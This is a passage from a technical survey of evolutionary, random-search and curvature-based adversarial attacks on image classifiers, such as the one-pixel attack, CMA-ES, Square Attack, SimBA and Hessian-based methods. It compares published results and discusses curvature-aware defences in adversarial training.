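Evolutionary and random search rely on comparing the losses of candidates, so replacing the loss with any increasing function of it doesn't change the outcome of any comparison. Comparisons also work where no useful gradient exists, for example when the attacker is choosing which pixel to change. Because a random change can be large, the search can jump away from a low peak in the loss. It can still get stuck where the loss is flat, because a comparison between candidates with equal losses doesn't favor either one.

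Evolutionary search is limited because each comparison gives at most one bit of information. An attacker looking for one particular corner of the ℓ∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image would need at least 3,072 comparisons to identify it. The search is practical only because many different perturbations fool the same model.

### Differential evolution and the one-pixel attack

Suppose the attacker may change only one pixel of a colour image. Five numbers describe the perturbation: the pixel's row, its column and three colour values. The one-pixel attack of Su, Vargas and Sakurai searches this five-dimensional space by differential evolution:

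1. Draw a population of random candidates, each a list of five numbers.
2. For each candidate, pick three members of the population at random, a, b and c, and form a child a + F(b − c), where F is a fixed number such as 0.5.
3. Query the model on the child. If the child gives the true class a lower probability than the candidate does, the child replaces the candidate.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the model makes an error or the queries run out.

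The difference b − c sets the size of each move. While the candidates are scattered over the image, the differences are large, so children land far from their parents. As the candidates gather around a promising pixel, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer.

The original attack succeeded on 16.04 per cent of ImageNet photographs against AlexNet, with an average of 25,600 queries. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) repeated the experiment with a limit of 40,000 queries and got 15.4 per cent. With 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 7.1 per cent of images against Inception-v3 and 11.1 per cent against VGG-16. A 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so trying just the eight most extreme colour changes at each pixel would take about 401,000 queries.

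The population seems to matter here. A search with a single candidate succeeded on only 5.9 per cent of the AlexNet images, and natural evolution strategies, the gradient estimator described earlier, succeeded on 1.7 per cent. The usual sampling spread in these tests was 0.001 of the image's width, or about a fifth of a pixel, so most of the estimator's samples would have fallen on the same pixel and given no information about where to move.

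### Genetic algorithms

Genetic algorithms add crossover, which combines two parents into a child. GenAttack, which Alzantot and colleagues published in 2019, applies the idea to perturbations of the whole image. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, use a standard version modelled on it as their baseline:

1. Draw 30 random perturbations within the budget.
2. Rank them by the probability that the model gives the true class, lowest first, with any that already cause an error at the top.
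3. Copy the best five unchanged into the next generation.
4. Choose each parent by a tournament, which means drawing three candidates at random and taking the best.
5. Build each child by taking every entry from one parent or the other with equal probability.
6. With probability 0.2, add a little Gaussian noise to the child, then project it back into the budget.
7. Fill the rest of the next generation with the best children, and repeat from step 2 for up to 1,000 generations.

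Tournament selection only needs to compare candidates' fitness. According to Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, GenAttack chooses parents with a probability that depends on their fitness. It therefore also uses the size of the fitness differences.

If the loss is roughly linear, a child's expected loss is about halfway between its parents' losses, so crossover alone makes no progress. Any gain comes from generating several children and keeping the best. Kim and colleagues add that mixing entries at random breaks up the spatial patterns that made the parents successful. Two perturbations that each fool the model can therefore produce a child that doesn't.

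### One parent, one child

The (1+1) evolution strategy has no population and no crossover. One parent produces one child at each step, and the better of the two survives. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, use the following version:

1. Start at w = 0 with a scale σ = 1.
2. Draw a random list u and propose w + σu.
3. If the proposal is at least as good as w, move to it and double σ. If not, stay at w and divide σ by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19.
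4. Repeat from step 2.

One success doubles σ and four failures halve it, so σ is stable when one proposal in five succeeds. It grows when more succeed, because the steps are probably too small, and shrinks when fewer do, because the steps overshoot. This is the one-fifth rule, which dates from the 1960s.

To stay within an ℓ∞ budget, Meunier and colleagues search over w and set δ = ε tanh w, much as Carlini and Wagner did for pixel values. The best perturbations tend to have entries close to +ε or −ε, which tanh reaches only as w goes to infinity, so very large steps help the search. They therefore draw u from a Cauchy distribution, under which about 6 per cent of the entries are more than ten times the scale, whereas such entries would practically never occur under a Gaussian. The attack succeeded on 97.3 per cent of ImageNet photographs within 10,000 queries with the Cauchy distribution,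 against 92.8 per cent with the Gaussian.

### Learning the shape of the search

A (1+1) strategy adjusts how far it searches but treats all directions alike. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also learns which directions deserve longer steps. It draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution with mean m, scale σ and covariance matrix C, which starts as the identity. Each generation has five steps:

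1. Draw λ candidates xᵢ from the Gaussian, and query the model on each.
2. Rank them by loss and keep the best μ, giving the better ones larger weights wᵢ that sum to 1.
3. Add the latest move of the mean to a fading record p of its recent moves.
4. Update the covariance with the kept candidates:

C ← (1 − c)C + (c/b) ppᵀ + c(1 − 1/b) Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ, where yᵢ = (xᵢ − m)/σ.

5. Move m to the weighted average Σ wᵢxᵢ, and adjust σ.

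Here c sets how quickly C changes, and b divides the update between the two kinds of evidence. The scale σ grows when the mean keeps moving in the same direction and shrinks when its successive moves cancel out.

Step 4 measures yᵢ from the old mean, so successful moves stretch C in their direction. If the loss rises steadily along one coordinate, the best fifth of the candidates have about 2.2 times the usual mean squared displacement along it, and the usual amount along the others. The next generation then spreads further along that coordinate.

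The covariance matrix C that CMA-ES learns can serve the same purpose as a Hessian H. Suppose CMA-ES is minimising a quadratic whose curvature is 4 along one coordinate and 1 along the other. The points of equal loss form an ellipse half as wide in the steep coordinate. Candidates far out along the steep coordinate rank badly, so the selected candidates form about the same shape as the ellipse. C then approaches a multiple of H⁻¹, with a quarter as much variance along the steep coordinate as along the other. Sampling from a Gaussian with this covariance has the same effect as Ye and colleagues' Hessian-aware attack, which multiplies random directions by an estimate of H^(−1/2), but CMA-ES uses only the candidates' rankings.

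When an attacker maximises an upward-curving loss, the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ is the wrong matrix to use, as it was in the Newton step. Evolutionary search avoids this problem by ranking candidates by their loss, so the attacker doesn't have to know the sign of the curvature. Candidates that move far along the most curved direction gain the most loss, so they survive and the covariance matrix C stretches in that direction.

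### High dimensions and tiles

Like other second-order methods, CMA-ES scales poorly with input dimension. C has as many entries as the input Hessian, and drawing candidates requires the square root of C, which makes the method extremely slow in high dimensions. One solution is to keep only the diagonal of C. Computation then grows linearly with d, but the search can adapt only the step size for each coordinate and misses relationships between coordinates.

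The other solution is to search over fewer coordinates. Meunier and colleagues use the tiles from Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry's attack, which give every pixel in a square the same change. A 50-by-50 grid with three colours has 7,500 unknowns, few enough for a full covariance matrix.

CMA-ES probably learns little curvature even then. The matrix C has 28 million distinct entries, and the average successful untargeted attack took 630 queries. With the default population for this dimension, about 30, that allows only about 21 updates. These may pick out a few useful directions, but most of the matrix must stay close to its initial value. Much of the attack's success probably comes from averaging the best candidates and adjusting σ.

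Tiles also make the problem easier for a reason unrelated to dimension. Meunier and colleagues found that convolutional networks often misclassify an image after a single random draw that shifts each tile by +ε or −ε. The most effective number of tiles was the same for three networks and several budgets. Random search, which in this test drew each sample without using earlier results, succeeded on 38 per cent of images at ε = 0.05, and half of those successes took no more than five or six queries. Evolution strategies raise the success rate to well over 90 per cent, but their very low median query counts are due in large part to lucky first draws.

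### Better random moves

Other attacks keep a single candidate and put their ingenuity into the choice of random move.

The **Boundary Attack**, by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), needs only the model's predicted labels. The attacker starts from a heavily perturbed image that the model misclassifies. Each proposal combines a random sideways step, which keeps the distance to the original image x about the same, with a small step towards x. The attacker accepts the proposal if the model still misclassifies it. Since the attacker can measure the distance to x without querying the model, a single label is enough to tell whether the proposal is better. The attacker adjusts the step sizes so that a reasonable share of proposals succeed. A rejected proposal leaves the current image unchanged, whereas HopSkipJump makes use of every label.

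**SimBA** needs the model's output scores. The attacker chooses a set of perpendicular directions, such as single pixels or spatial frequencies. At each step, the attacker picks one at random and tries a move of fixed length τ along it. If the loss doesn't improve, the attacker tries the opposite move, and if neither helps, leaves the image unchanged. Each step therefore takes one or two queries. Because the directions are perpendicular, k accepted moves in different directions give a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of exactly τ√k before clipping. With τ = 0.2, for example, 225 moves give a length of 3.

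When it searched over spatial frequencies, SimBA had a published success rate of 97.8 per cent against Inception-v3, with an average of 1,283 queries and an average ℓ2 length of 3.1. Roith and colleagues ran the public code and got 86.9 per cent, with 2,112 queries per success and a length of 4.6. They suspect the set-ups differed, possibly in the choice of images.

**Corner search**, by Moon, An and Song (2019), restricts every entry of δ to +ε or −ε. Moon and colleagues noticed that PGD's perturbations lie mostly at corners of the ℓ∞ ball. This is expected if the loss is roughly linear. It would also hold if the loss curved upwards throughout the ball, because such a function reaches its maximum at a corner. The attack then only has to choose which entries get +ε. It switches the blocks of pixels that raise the loss most, switches some back when that helps, then splits the blocks into smaller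 ones and repeats. Moon and colleagues assume that switching a block usually helps less after other blocks have switched, so the attack saves queries by leaving blocks with small measured gains until later.

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2020), also uses changes of ±ε but starts with random vertical stripes. At each step the attacker picks a random square, changes each colour channel in it by a random choice of +ε or −ε, and keeps the result if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the search continues.

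Square patches suit convolutional networks because a convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A 3-by-3 filter fits entirely inside a 9-by-9 square at 49 positions. It fits at only 25 positions in a 3-by-27 strip, which has the same area, and at none in a line of 81 pixels. Inside the square, each colour channel changes in the same direction at every pixel, so the effects on a filter that averages its inputs add up. If the direction were random at each pixel, the typical effect on a 3-by-3 averaging filter would be only a third as large. A filter that detects edges would respond to the square's border but barely to its inside.

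Square Attack's published median against VGG-16 is one query, so the initial stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images the attack eventually succeeded on. The reported averages are 31 queries for VGG-16, 73 for ResNet-50 and 197 for Inception-v3, with failures on at most 0.3 per cent of images.

### Comparing the evolutionary attacks

Meunier and colleagues compared several of these methods on Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05. They ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 images with a limit of 10,000 queries per image, and targeted attacks on 1,000 images with a limit of 100,000. The evolution strategies below searched a 50-by-50 grid of tiles. "Corner CMA" is a diagonal CMA-ES that learns the probability of +ε for each tile.

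| Attack | Untargeted success | Mean queries | Median queries | Targeted success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner search (Moon) | 98.4% | 702 | 222 | 100% | 7,184 |
| (1+1), Cauchy | 97.3% | 510 | 63 | 83.2% | 9,789 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 98.7% | 623 | 191 | 94.0% | 6,768 |
| Full CMA-ES | 99.2% | 630 | 259 | 100% | 6,662 |
| Corner CMA | 97.4% | 485 | 38 | 64.2% | 8,957 |

The averages must exclude failures, because random search averaged 527 queries in the same test while failing on 62 per cent of images. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the untargeted ranking changes and full CMA-ES comes first with an average of about 705, ahead of corner CMA (732), diagonal CMA-ES (745), the (1+1) strategy (766) and corner search (851). These differences are fairly small. The targeted results separate the methods much more clearly, as only full CMA-ES and corner search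 succeeded every time. However, full CMA-ES took much longer to run, which query counts don't measure.

Some optimisers did badly on the same problem. Differential evolution succeeded on at most 79 per cent of images, which Meunier and colleagues attribute to slow progress towards an optimum at infinity. Powell's method succeeded on at most 14 per cent, worse than random search. It starts by searching along one coordinate at a time, so with thousands of coordinates it uses most of its queries before it can combine the results.

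Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, also found CMA-ES strongest. They searched 32-by-32 perturbations, enlarged them to full size and allowed 10,000 queries. Their success rates on ResNet-50 were:

| Method | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | Untargeted, ε = 0.01 | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1) | 70.7% | 22.1% | 6.2% |
| Natural evolution strategies | 89.8% | 35.7% | 4.2% |
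| CMA-ES | 99.9% | 83.5% | 77.1% |

At ε = 0.05, the (1+1) strategy averaged 2,994 queries over all images, ten times as many as CMA-ES. When it succeeded, it averaged fewer queries than CMA-ES (89 against 281) because it succeeded mainly on easy images.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES performed best because it used a population of 25 candidates, while the other two methods handled one at a time. Using a single candidate seriously handicaps natural evolution strategies, which average over many samples to cancel noise. The (1+1) strategy also seems weaker than it should be. On Inception-v3 it succeeded on 69.5 per cent of images, while Meunier and colleagues' Gaussian version succeeded on 87.6 per cent on a similar grid. One possible reason is how each study enforced the perturbation budget. Qiu and colleagues drew starting values from a standard Gaussian and clipped them to ±0.05.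 About 96 per cent of such values lie outside that range, so if the search kept the unclipped values, a small change to most of them would not have changed the image. Roith and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect with diagonal CMA-ES, which averaged 984 queries with projection just before each query and 840 with tanh.

Zarzecki and Arabas tested seven general-purpose optimisers in August 2026, with default settings, populations of 500 and up to 500 iterations. JADE, SADE and SHADE are versions of differential evolution that adjust their own settings during the search. The grey wolf optimiser moves candidates towards the current leaders, and INFO moves them using weighted averages of the population. All seven searched the full image without tiles and maximised the loss minus α‖δ‖₂². Their success rates on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1 were:

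| Optimiser | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical evolutionary algorithm | 61.0% | 97.4% |
| Differential evolution | 59.7% | 74.0% |
| JADE | 50.7% | 81.8% |
| SHADE | 40.3% | 89.6% |
| SADE | 37.7% | 66.2% |
| Grey wolf | 32.5% | 62.3% |
| INFO | 26.0% | 53.3% |

These budgets are three and six times the usual 8/255. At ε = 0.01, no optimiser succeeded on more than about 5 per cent of images at any value of α. The percentages imply a sample of about 77 images, so gaps of a few points mean little. Without the size penalty (α = 0), every success on CIFAR-10 came from the random initial population, so the optimisers added nothing to random sampling. The test is therefore better evidence of how untuned optimisers perform in 3,072 dimensions than of the best that evolutionary search can do.

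Zarzecki and Arabas also argue that the problem needs global search because it has many local optima. They ran a simple local search from many random seeds, and it ended at different perturbations with different objective values. But the search stops raising the loss at the first misclassification and then shrinks each changed entry in turn, so it could end at different points on one continuous boundary. Many optima would also favor a population-based search only if some were much better than others, and the Mądry group's 100,000 PGD runs per image ended at nearly equal loss values.

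### Moving towards a consensus

Consensus-based optimisation is a population method with a more developed mathematical theory. Roith and colleagues applied it to adversarial attacks. The attacker first computes a consensus point, an average of the candidates xₙ weighted by their losses:

q = Σ exp(αL(xₙ)) xₙ / Σ exp(αL(xₙ)).

With α = 0, this is the plain average. If two candidates have losses of 1 and 2, the better one gets 73 per cent of the weight at α = 1 and more than 99.99 per cent at α = 10. For very large α, only the identity of the best candidate matters. Each candidate then drifts towards q and receives some random noise:

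xₙ ← xₙ − τλ(xₙ − q) + √τ σ(xₙ − q)ξₙ.

Here τ is the step size, λ is the strength of the drift and σ is the strength of the noise. ξₙ is a list of Gaussian numbers that multiplies xₙ − q entry by entry. Candidates far from the consensus get more noise, so they explore widely, and the noise shrinks as the population converges.

Two changes turn this into something very close to natural evolution strategies. If τλ = 1, every candidate jumps straight to the consensus point. If the noise also has a fixed spread s, the consensus point itself moves by

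s Σ exp(αL(q + sξₙ)) ξₙ / Σ exp(αL(q + sξₙ)).

This variant is called consensus hopping. Natural evolution strategies also average random directions, but weight them by L instead of a normalised exponential of L. For small s, exp(αL(q + sξ)) is close to exp(αL(q)) (1 + αs ξᵀg), so consensus hopping's average move is approximately αs²g, a step along the gradient. Roith and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples and a smooth loss, both methods follow the gradient with errors of comparable size. In a targeted CIFAR-10 test at ε = 0.05, the two methods averaged 1,823 and 1,833 queries.

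The full consensus method, which keeps its candidates spread out, averaged 494 queries in the same test, while diagonal CMA-ES averaged 840. The consensus method lost this advantage on harder problems. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, it failed on 3.5 per cent of images and averaged 14,478 queries on the rest. In Meunier and colleagues' study, full CMA-ES had no failures and averaged 6,662 queries. Roith and colleagues don't have a full explanation for this.

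They also tested how much the choice of random move matters. Against Inception-v3, the consensus method failed on 20.9 per cent of images when it searched over the sizes and positions of 50 squares, but on only 1.2 per cent when they changed its noise so that each move added a random square, as in Square Attack. In an ℓ2 test, switching to SimBA-style moves, which change one spatial frequency at a time, raised its success rate from 19.6 to 59.1 per cent. Square Attack and SimBA still did better, though the SimBA comparison isn't quite fair, because SimBA's perturbations averaged a length of 4.6 in the re-run and the consensus method had a budget of 3. In both tests, moves suited to image classifiers made a large difference without any change to how the population shares information.

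### Adding gradients to crossover

Evolutionary attackers with white-box access can use gradients too. Kim and colleagues' attack, MoCo-EA, keeps the genetic algorithm described earlier but replaces its entry-by-entry crossover. It joins two parents, δ₁ and δ₂, with a curve:

B(t) = (1 − t)²δ₁ + 2t(1 − t)δ_c + t²δ₂, for t between 0 and 1.

A quadratic Bézier curve runs from one parent to the other, bending towards a control point δ_c that starts halfway between them. The attacker uses five gradient steps to move δ_c and raise the total loss at t = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The best point tested on each half of the curve becomes a child.

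The idea rests on what Kim and colleagues call adversarial mode connectivity. They ran PGD twice on the same image from different random starts and joined the two resulting perturbations with an optimised curve. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at least 99.9 per cent of the points they tested along these curves fooled the model. They also joined perturbations made for two different images and tested whether each point fooled the model on both. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, about 99 per cent of points on the optimised curve did, compared with about 35 per cent on a straight line.

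With a population of 30, MoCo-EA was far more efficient than the plain genetic algorithm. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, it raised the success rate from 93.3 to 100 per cent and cut the average number of forward passes from 12,329 to 628. Under ℓ2, the success rate rose from 6.7 to 100 per cent. The forward-pass counts exclude MoCo-EA's backward passes. Each generation of MoCo-EA takes 345 forward passes and the equivalent of 225 backward passes, compared with 30 forward passes for the plain algorithm.

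It is less clear that crossover explains these results. On ImageNet under ℓ∞ and ℓ2, every attack succeeded after a single generation, so there was almost no evolution. The plain algorithm had no access to gradients, and 40 steps of PGD take only 40 forward and 40 backward passes. For a single image, the straight line between two PGD perturbations also fooled the ImageNet model at every point tested under ℓ∞ and ℓ2, so the curve wasn't needed to keep the children adversarial. A more informative baseline would use the same number of gradient computations to improve each member of the population separately.

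## Does curvature find better perturbations than the gradient alone?

Second-order attacks can help only if the loss has curvature that an attacker can use within the perturbation budget. For the most common kind of image classifier, the curvature at any single point has an exact and fairly simple form, which limits how much a Newton-type attack can gain.

### The Hessian of a ReLU network

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, proved two facts about networks with ReLU activations, convolutional or fully connected layers, and a cross-entropy loss. The input Hessian H has no negative eigenvalues, so the loss never curves downwards. The rank of H, the number of independent directions in which the loss curves, is at most the number of classes. Both facts hold at all inputs except a set with zero volume.

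The proof applies the chain rule twice. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the c class scores z(k) with respect to the input, and let S be the c-by-c matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those scores. Then

H = JᵀSJ + Σₖ (∂L/∂z(k)) ∇²z(k).

Within a linear region of a ReLU network, every ∇²z(k) is zero and only JᵀSJ remains. The entries of S are p(k)(1 − p(k)) on the diagonal and −p(j)p(k) elsewhere. If a perturbation δ changes the scores by u = Jδ, it follows that

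δᵀHδ = Σₖ p(k)u(k)² − (Σₖ p(k)u(k))².

This is the variance of the score changes, weighted by the model's probabilities, so it can't be negative. The rank bound holds because S has only c rows. In fact the rank is at most c − 1, since raising every score by the same amount gives a variance of zero. For a CIFAR-10 image, the loss therefore curves in at most nine of 3,072 independent directions.

Without negative curvature, an attacker can use conjugate gradients, which is why Yao and colleagues wanted the result. The attacker then has to reverse the Newton step and use H⁻¹g, as in the earlier two-input example.

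If the score gradients are linearly independent, the formula for H implies that the reversed Newton step, the shortest solution of Hδ = g, is the shortest perturbation that raises every gap z(k) − z(y) by the same amount, 1/p(y). The gradient is Σ p(k)(∇z(k) − ∇z(y)) over the wrong classes, so it gives more weight to the likelier ones. An untargeted attacker needs only one wrong class to overtake the right one, but the reversed Newton step raises all nine gaps equally, including those for classes with no realistic chance of doing so. With two classes, the gradient and the reversed Newton step point in the same direction, so the Hessian adds nothing.

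The theorem doesn't cover smooth activations such as GELU and Swish. Their second derivatives aren't zero, so the second term in H remains, and it can have either sign and a much higher rank. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) studies smooth activations with adjustable curvature. One is softplus, (1/α) ln(1 + exp(αx)), whose second derivative peaks at α/4. As α grows, its slope rises from 0 to 1 more abruptly around x = 0. In the limit softplus becomes ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, where the second derivative doesn't exist.

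The words "almost everywhere" exclude the kinks between linear regions, which are the only places where the slope of a ReLU network's scores changes. For example, the function x − 2 max(0, x), which equals −|x|, has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at its peak. A network's loss can have peaks and saddle points of this kind even though its Hessian is never negative where it is defined, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the loss non-convex.

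Even the curvature the theorem describes may shrink too quickly to be useful. In one of Yao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the largest eigenvalue of H averaged about 200 on test images. Suppose a two-class model has this curvature at a point where it assigns each class a probability of 50 per cent. The gradient of its score gap then has a length of √800, or about 28. Moving 0.14 along that gradient changes the gap by 4, which reduces the probability of one class to 2 per cent and the curvature to about 14. A sign perturbation with ε = 0.02 has an ℓ2 length of 1.1, about eight times that distance.

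### A direct comparison

Yao and colleagues also tested attacks that use H⁻¹g against attacks that use g. They solved for H⁻¹g approximately by conjugate gradients, then either took its signs or scaled it to a fixed ℓ2 length. The budgets were 0.02 in ℓ∞ and 1.2 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 0.1 and 2.8 on MNIST. The table gives the accuracy of small undefended convolutional networks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
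|---|---|---|
| None | 79.46% | 99.32% |
| Sign of g, one step | 15.25% | 60.37% |
| Sign of g, ten steps | 4.46% | 77.27% |
| Sign of H⁻¹g | 29.64% | 82.04% |
| g, scaled to the ℓ2 budget | 12.37% | 14.32% |
| H⁻¹g, scaled to the ℓ2 budget | 22.93% | 33.21% |

Using the Hessian made the one-step attack weaker in all four comparisons and took more computation. On CIFAR-10, the network classified nearly twice as many images correctly under the Hessian attacks as under the plain ones, while taking ten gradient steps reduced accuracy much further. On MNIST, the ten-step attack did much worse than a single step, which shouldn't happen with a working iterative attack. Its settings or implementation were probably wrong, so only CIFAR-10 provides an informative comparison with ten steps.

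Yao and colleagues nevertheless write that the second-order attacks look good on MNIST, and they may have had adversarial training in mind. An MNIST network trained on the ℓ2 Hessian perturbations averaged 91.3 per cent accuracy over the five attacks, against 87.6 and 88.5 per cent for networks trained on sign perturbations. Training on plain ℓ2 gradient perturbations did better, at 94.1 per cent. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on gradient perturbations averaged 59 to 63 per cent, and those trained on Hessian perturbations 50 to 52 per cent. All of these perturbations were computed on the original undefended network, so the averages measure how well they transfer to the trained networks. Those networks may be much more vulnerable to a direct attack.

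Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on CIFAR-10. One is that the low rank of H causes numerical problems for the solver. Where the curvature is zero or tiny, dividing by it can turn a small error in g into a very large one. They suggest that better preconditioning, which rescales the problem before solving it, might help. But low rank alone shouldn't make the equation unsolvable, because in exact arithmetic g lies entirely within the directions in which the loss curves.

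Yao and colleagues' other explanation is that the input Hessian is a poor indicator of how robust a network is. For example, a CIFAR-10 network trained on batches of 512 images had a smaller average gradient and a smaller top eigenvalue than one trained on batches of 32, yet its accuracy under the sign attack at ε = 0.02 was 12.9 per cent, against 31.2 per cent for the other network. They conclude that an attacker should aim for the decision boundary instead of just raising the loss. This may be good advice, but it doesn't explain why the Hessian attacks did worse than the gradient attacks, which also tried to raise the loss.

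A simpler explanation is that H⁻¹g favours the directions in which the loss curves least. A more accurate solver would only approximate H⁻¹g more closely. The test is good evidence against multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹, but much weaker evidence against using curvature at all, because none of the attacks solved the trust-region problem.

### Smoothing out the kinks

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, use curvature in a way that accounts for kinks. Their main aim was to explain how input features interact, but they also built attacks. They replace the network's output f with its average over Gaussian noise around the input, which is smooth even if f isn't. The Hessian of this average is approximately

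Ĥ = (1/nσ²) Σ δᵢ ∇f(x + δᵢ)ᵀ

over n random perturbations δᵢ, where σ is the spread of the noise. They then average Ĥ with its transpose to make it symmetric. For f(x) = max(0, x) at x = 0, the slope is 1 when δ is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the estimate tends to about 0.4/σ. With σ = 0.1 the smoothed curvature is 4, although the ordinary second derivative is zero on either side of the kink. Averaging the same n gradients also gives the smoothed gradient at almost no extra cost.

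Their attack builds a quadratic model of the probability of the predicted class and finds the perturbation within the ℓ2 budget that lowers it most. This is a trust-region problem, so the attack avoids the weakness of H⁻¹g. The table shows the percentage of 200 CIFAR-10 images on which an undefended ResNet-18 kept its original prediction:

| Information used | ε = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
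| Gradient | 69.0 | 51.5 | 41.0 | 34.0 | 21.5 |
| Gradient and Hessian | 68.0 | 51.5 | 40.5 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| Smoothed gradient | 65.0 | 42.0 | 27.5 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| Smoothed gradient and Hessian | 62.5 | 38.5 | 26.5 | 15.0 | 4.5 |

The ordinary Hessian made almost no difference. The smoothed Hessian strengthened the attack by 1 to 3.5 points at the four smaller budgets, but weakened it at the largest. A difference of 3.5 points is only seven images. Smoothing the gradient helped far more, strengthening the attack by 4 to 21.5 points. Results were similar on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a comparable set of clothing images), with the smoothed Hessian adding at most 2.5 points to the smoothed gradient.

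The attack gained little even though the quadratic model described the network much better. Torop and colleagues measured how well each model estimated the score of the predicted class at random points around an image. Adding the smoothed Hessian reduced the mean squared error about 13-fold within a radius of 0.25 and fourfold within a radius of 1. However, an attacker looks for an extreme point, where a model that is accurate on average can still be wrong.

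To keep the quadratic problem small, Torop and colleagues searched only among the eigenvectors that accounted for 80 per cent of the total size of the CIFAR-10 eigenvalues. This discarded any part of the gradient outside those directions, which may have hurt the attack at ε = 1.0.

All the attacks in the table take a single step, so the results don't show whether n steps of PGD would have worked better than using the same n gradients for smoothing. This matters because, according to Torop and colleagues' error bound, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of input coordinates.

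### Stronger attacks at a higher cost

Qian and colleagues claim larger gains for their GMRES attack. A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 adversarially trained with PGD was 42.9 per cent accurate under 20-step PGD, 40.6 per cent under AutoAttack and 38.2 per cent under the GMRES attack. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the corresponding figures were 55.4, 48.7 and 40.3 per cent. Beating AutoAttack by eight points on a defended model would be a substantial improvement.

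At the recommended solver precision, four steps of the attack compute at least 13 times as many gradients as 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, and about 150 times as many on ImageNet photographs. Qian and colleagues say 15 Hessian products per step are enough for CIFAR-10, but even the loosest precision they list requires 22.

The GMRES attack was not always the strongest either. When Qian and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on its perturbations, the network had 49.3 per cent accuracy under the GMRES attack and 46.0 per cent under AutoAttack. The trust-region experiments on Swish networks agree with SmoothHess and show only a slight advantage for the Hessian. They compared attacks at equal step counts, so they can't show whether the Hessian was worth the extra computation.

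### Curvature in training

Defenders also measure curvature, mostly so they can reduce it. Curvature regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss when the loss bends sharply around the training images. Ideally, this makes the loss nearly linear within the perturbation budget, so a small perturbation can't raise it much more than the gradient predicts.

Qian and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained with either of two second-order regularisers were more accurate than a PGD-trained network under PGD, but less accurate under AutoAttack. One regulariser, SOAR, was developed by Ma and colleagues and penalises a second-order estimate of the worst loss within the budget. The network trained with SOAR had 56.1 per cent accuracy under PGD and 19.7 per cent under AutoAttack. The figures were 49.6 and 39.3 per cent with the other regulariser, SCORPIO, and 42.9 and 40.6 per cent with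 PGD training. Qian and colleagues suggest that SOAR overfits to a particular loss function.

The tables for MNIST and CIFAR-10 give SOAR the same accuracy on ordinary images (87.95 per cent) and the same accuracy under PGD (56.06 per cent), so at least one table probably contains a copying error. The broader finding doesn't depend on these figures, because Ma and colleagues themselves found that SOAR was vulnerable to AutoAttack.

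Curvature also matters when training uses a one-step attack to save time. Such training can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD collapses towards zero within a few passes through the data. At the same time, accuracy under the one-step attack rises and can exceed accuracy on ordinary images.

Suppose the loss rises along the sign direction, peaks at a distance of 4/255 and returns to its starting value at 8/255. A one-step attack with ε = 8/255 lands where the loss is no higher than before, so the network seems robust. PGD takes shorter steps and can find the peak. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) observed a similar pattern after a collapse. The network resisted the one-step attack at some perturbation sizes and failed at others, including sizes much smaller than the one used in training. They call this epsilon overfitting.

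Their method for preventing the collapse, SORA (second-order adaptive), adjusts the length of the one-step attack to the curvature it encounters. For each batch of images, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of each image, compute the gradient g and let p = sign(g).
2. Move each coordinate along p by a random amount between 0 and α*, the current maximum step.
3. Run the usual backward pass to update the weights, and continue it one layer further to get g′, the gradient with respect to the perturbed image.
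4. Compute pᵀg′/‖g‖₁, which is the slope along p at the perturbed image divided by the slope at the starting point, and add it to a running average v.
5. Set α* for the next batch to 0.02/(1 − v), but never more than 2ε. If v is 1 or more, set it to 2ε.

When ε = 8/255, α* is capped at 2ε until v falls below about 0.68. If the slope halves over a typical step, α* is 0.04, or about 10/255. If the slope falls to zero, α* is 0.02. One-step training already requires both gradients, so measuring the curvature takes almost no extra computation.

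Teymourian and colleagues use the same two gradients to give warning of a collapse. Their alignment measure, PertAlign, is the cosine of the angle between g and g′. For a small step of size α along p,

1 − PertAlign ≈ ½α²‖h‖²,

where h is the part of Hp/‖g‖₂ at right angles to g. PertAlign therefore falls when curvature turns the gradient. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD and the one-step attack visibly diverged. GradAlign, an earlier measure that needs extra computation, began to fall at about the same time.

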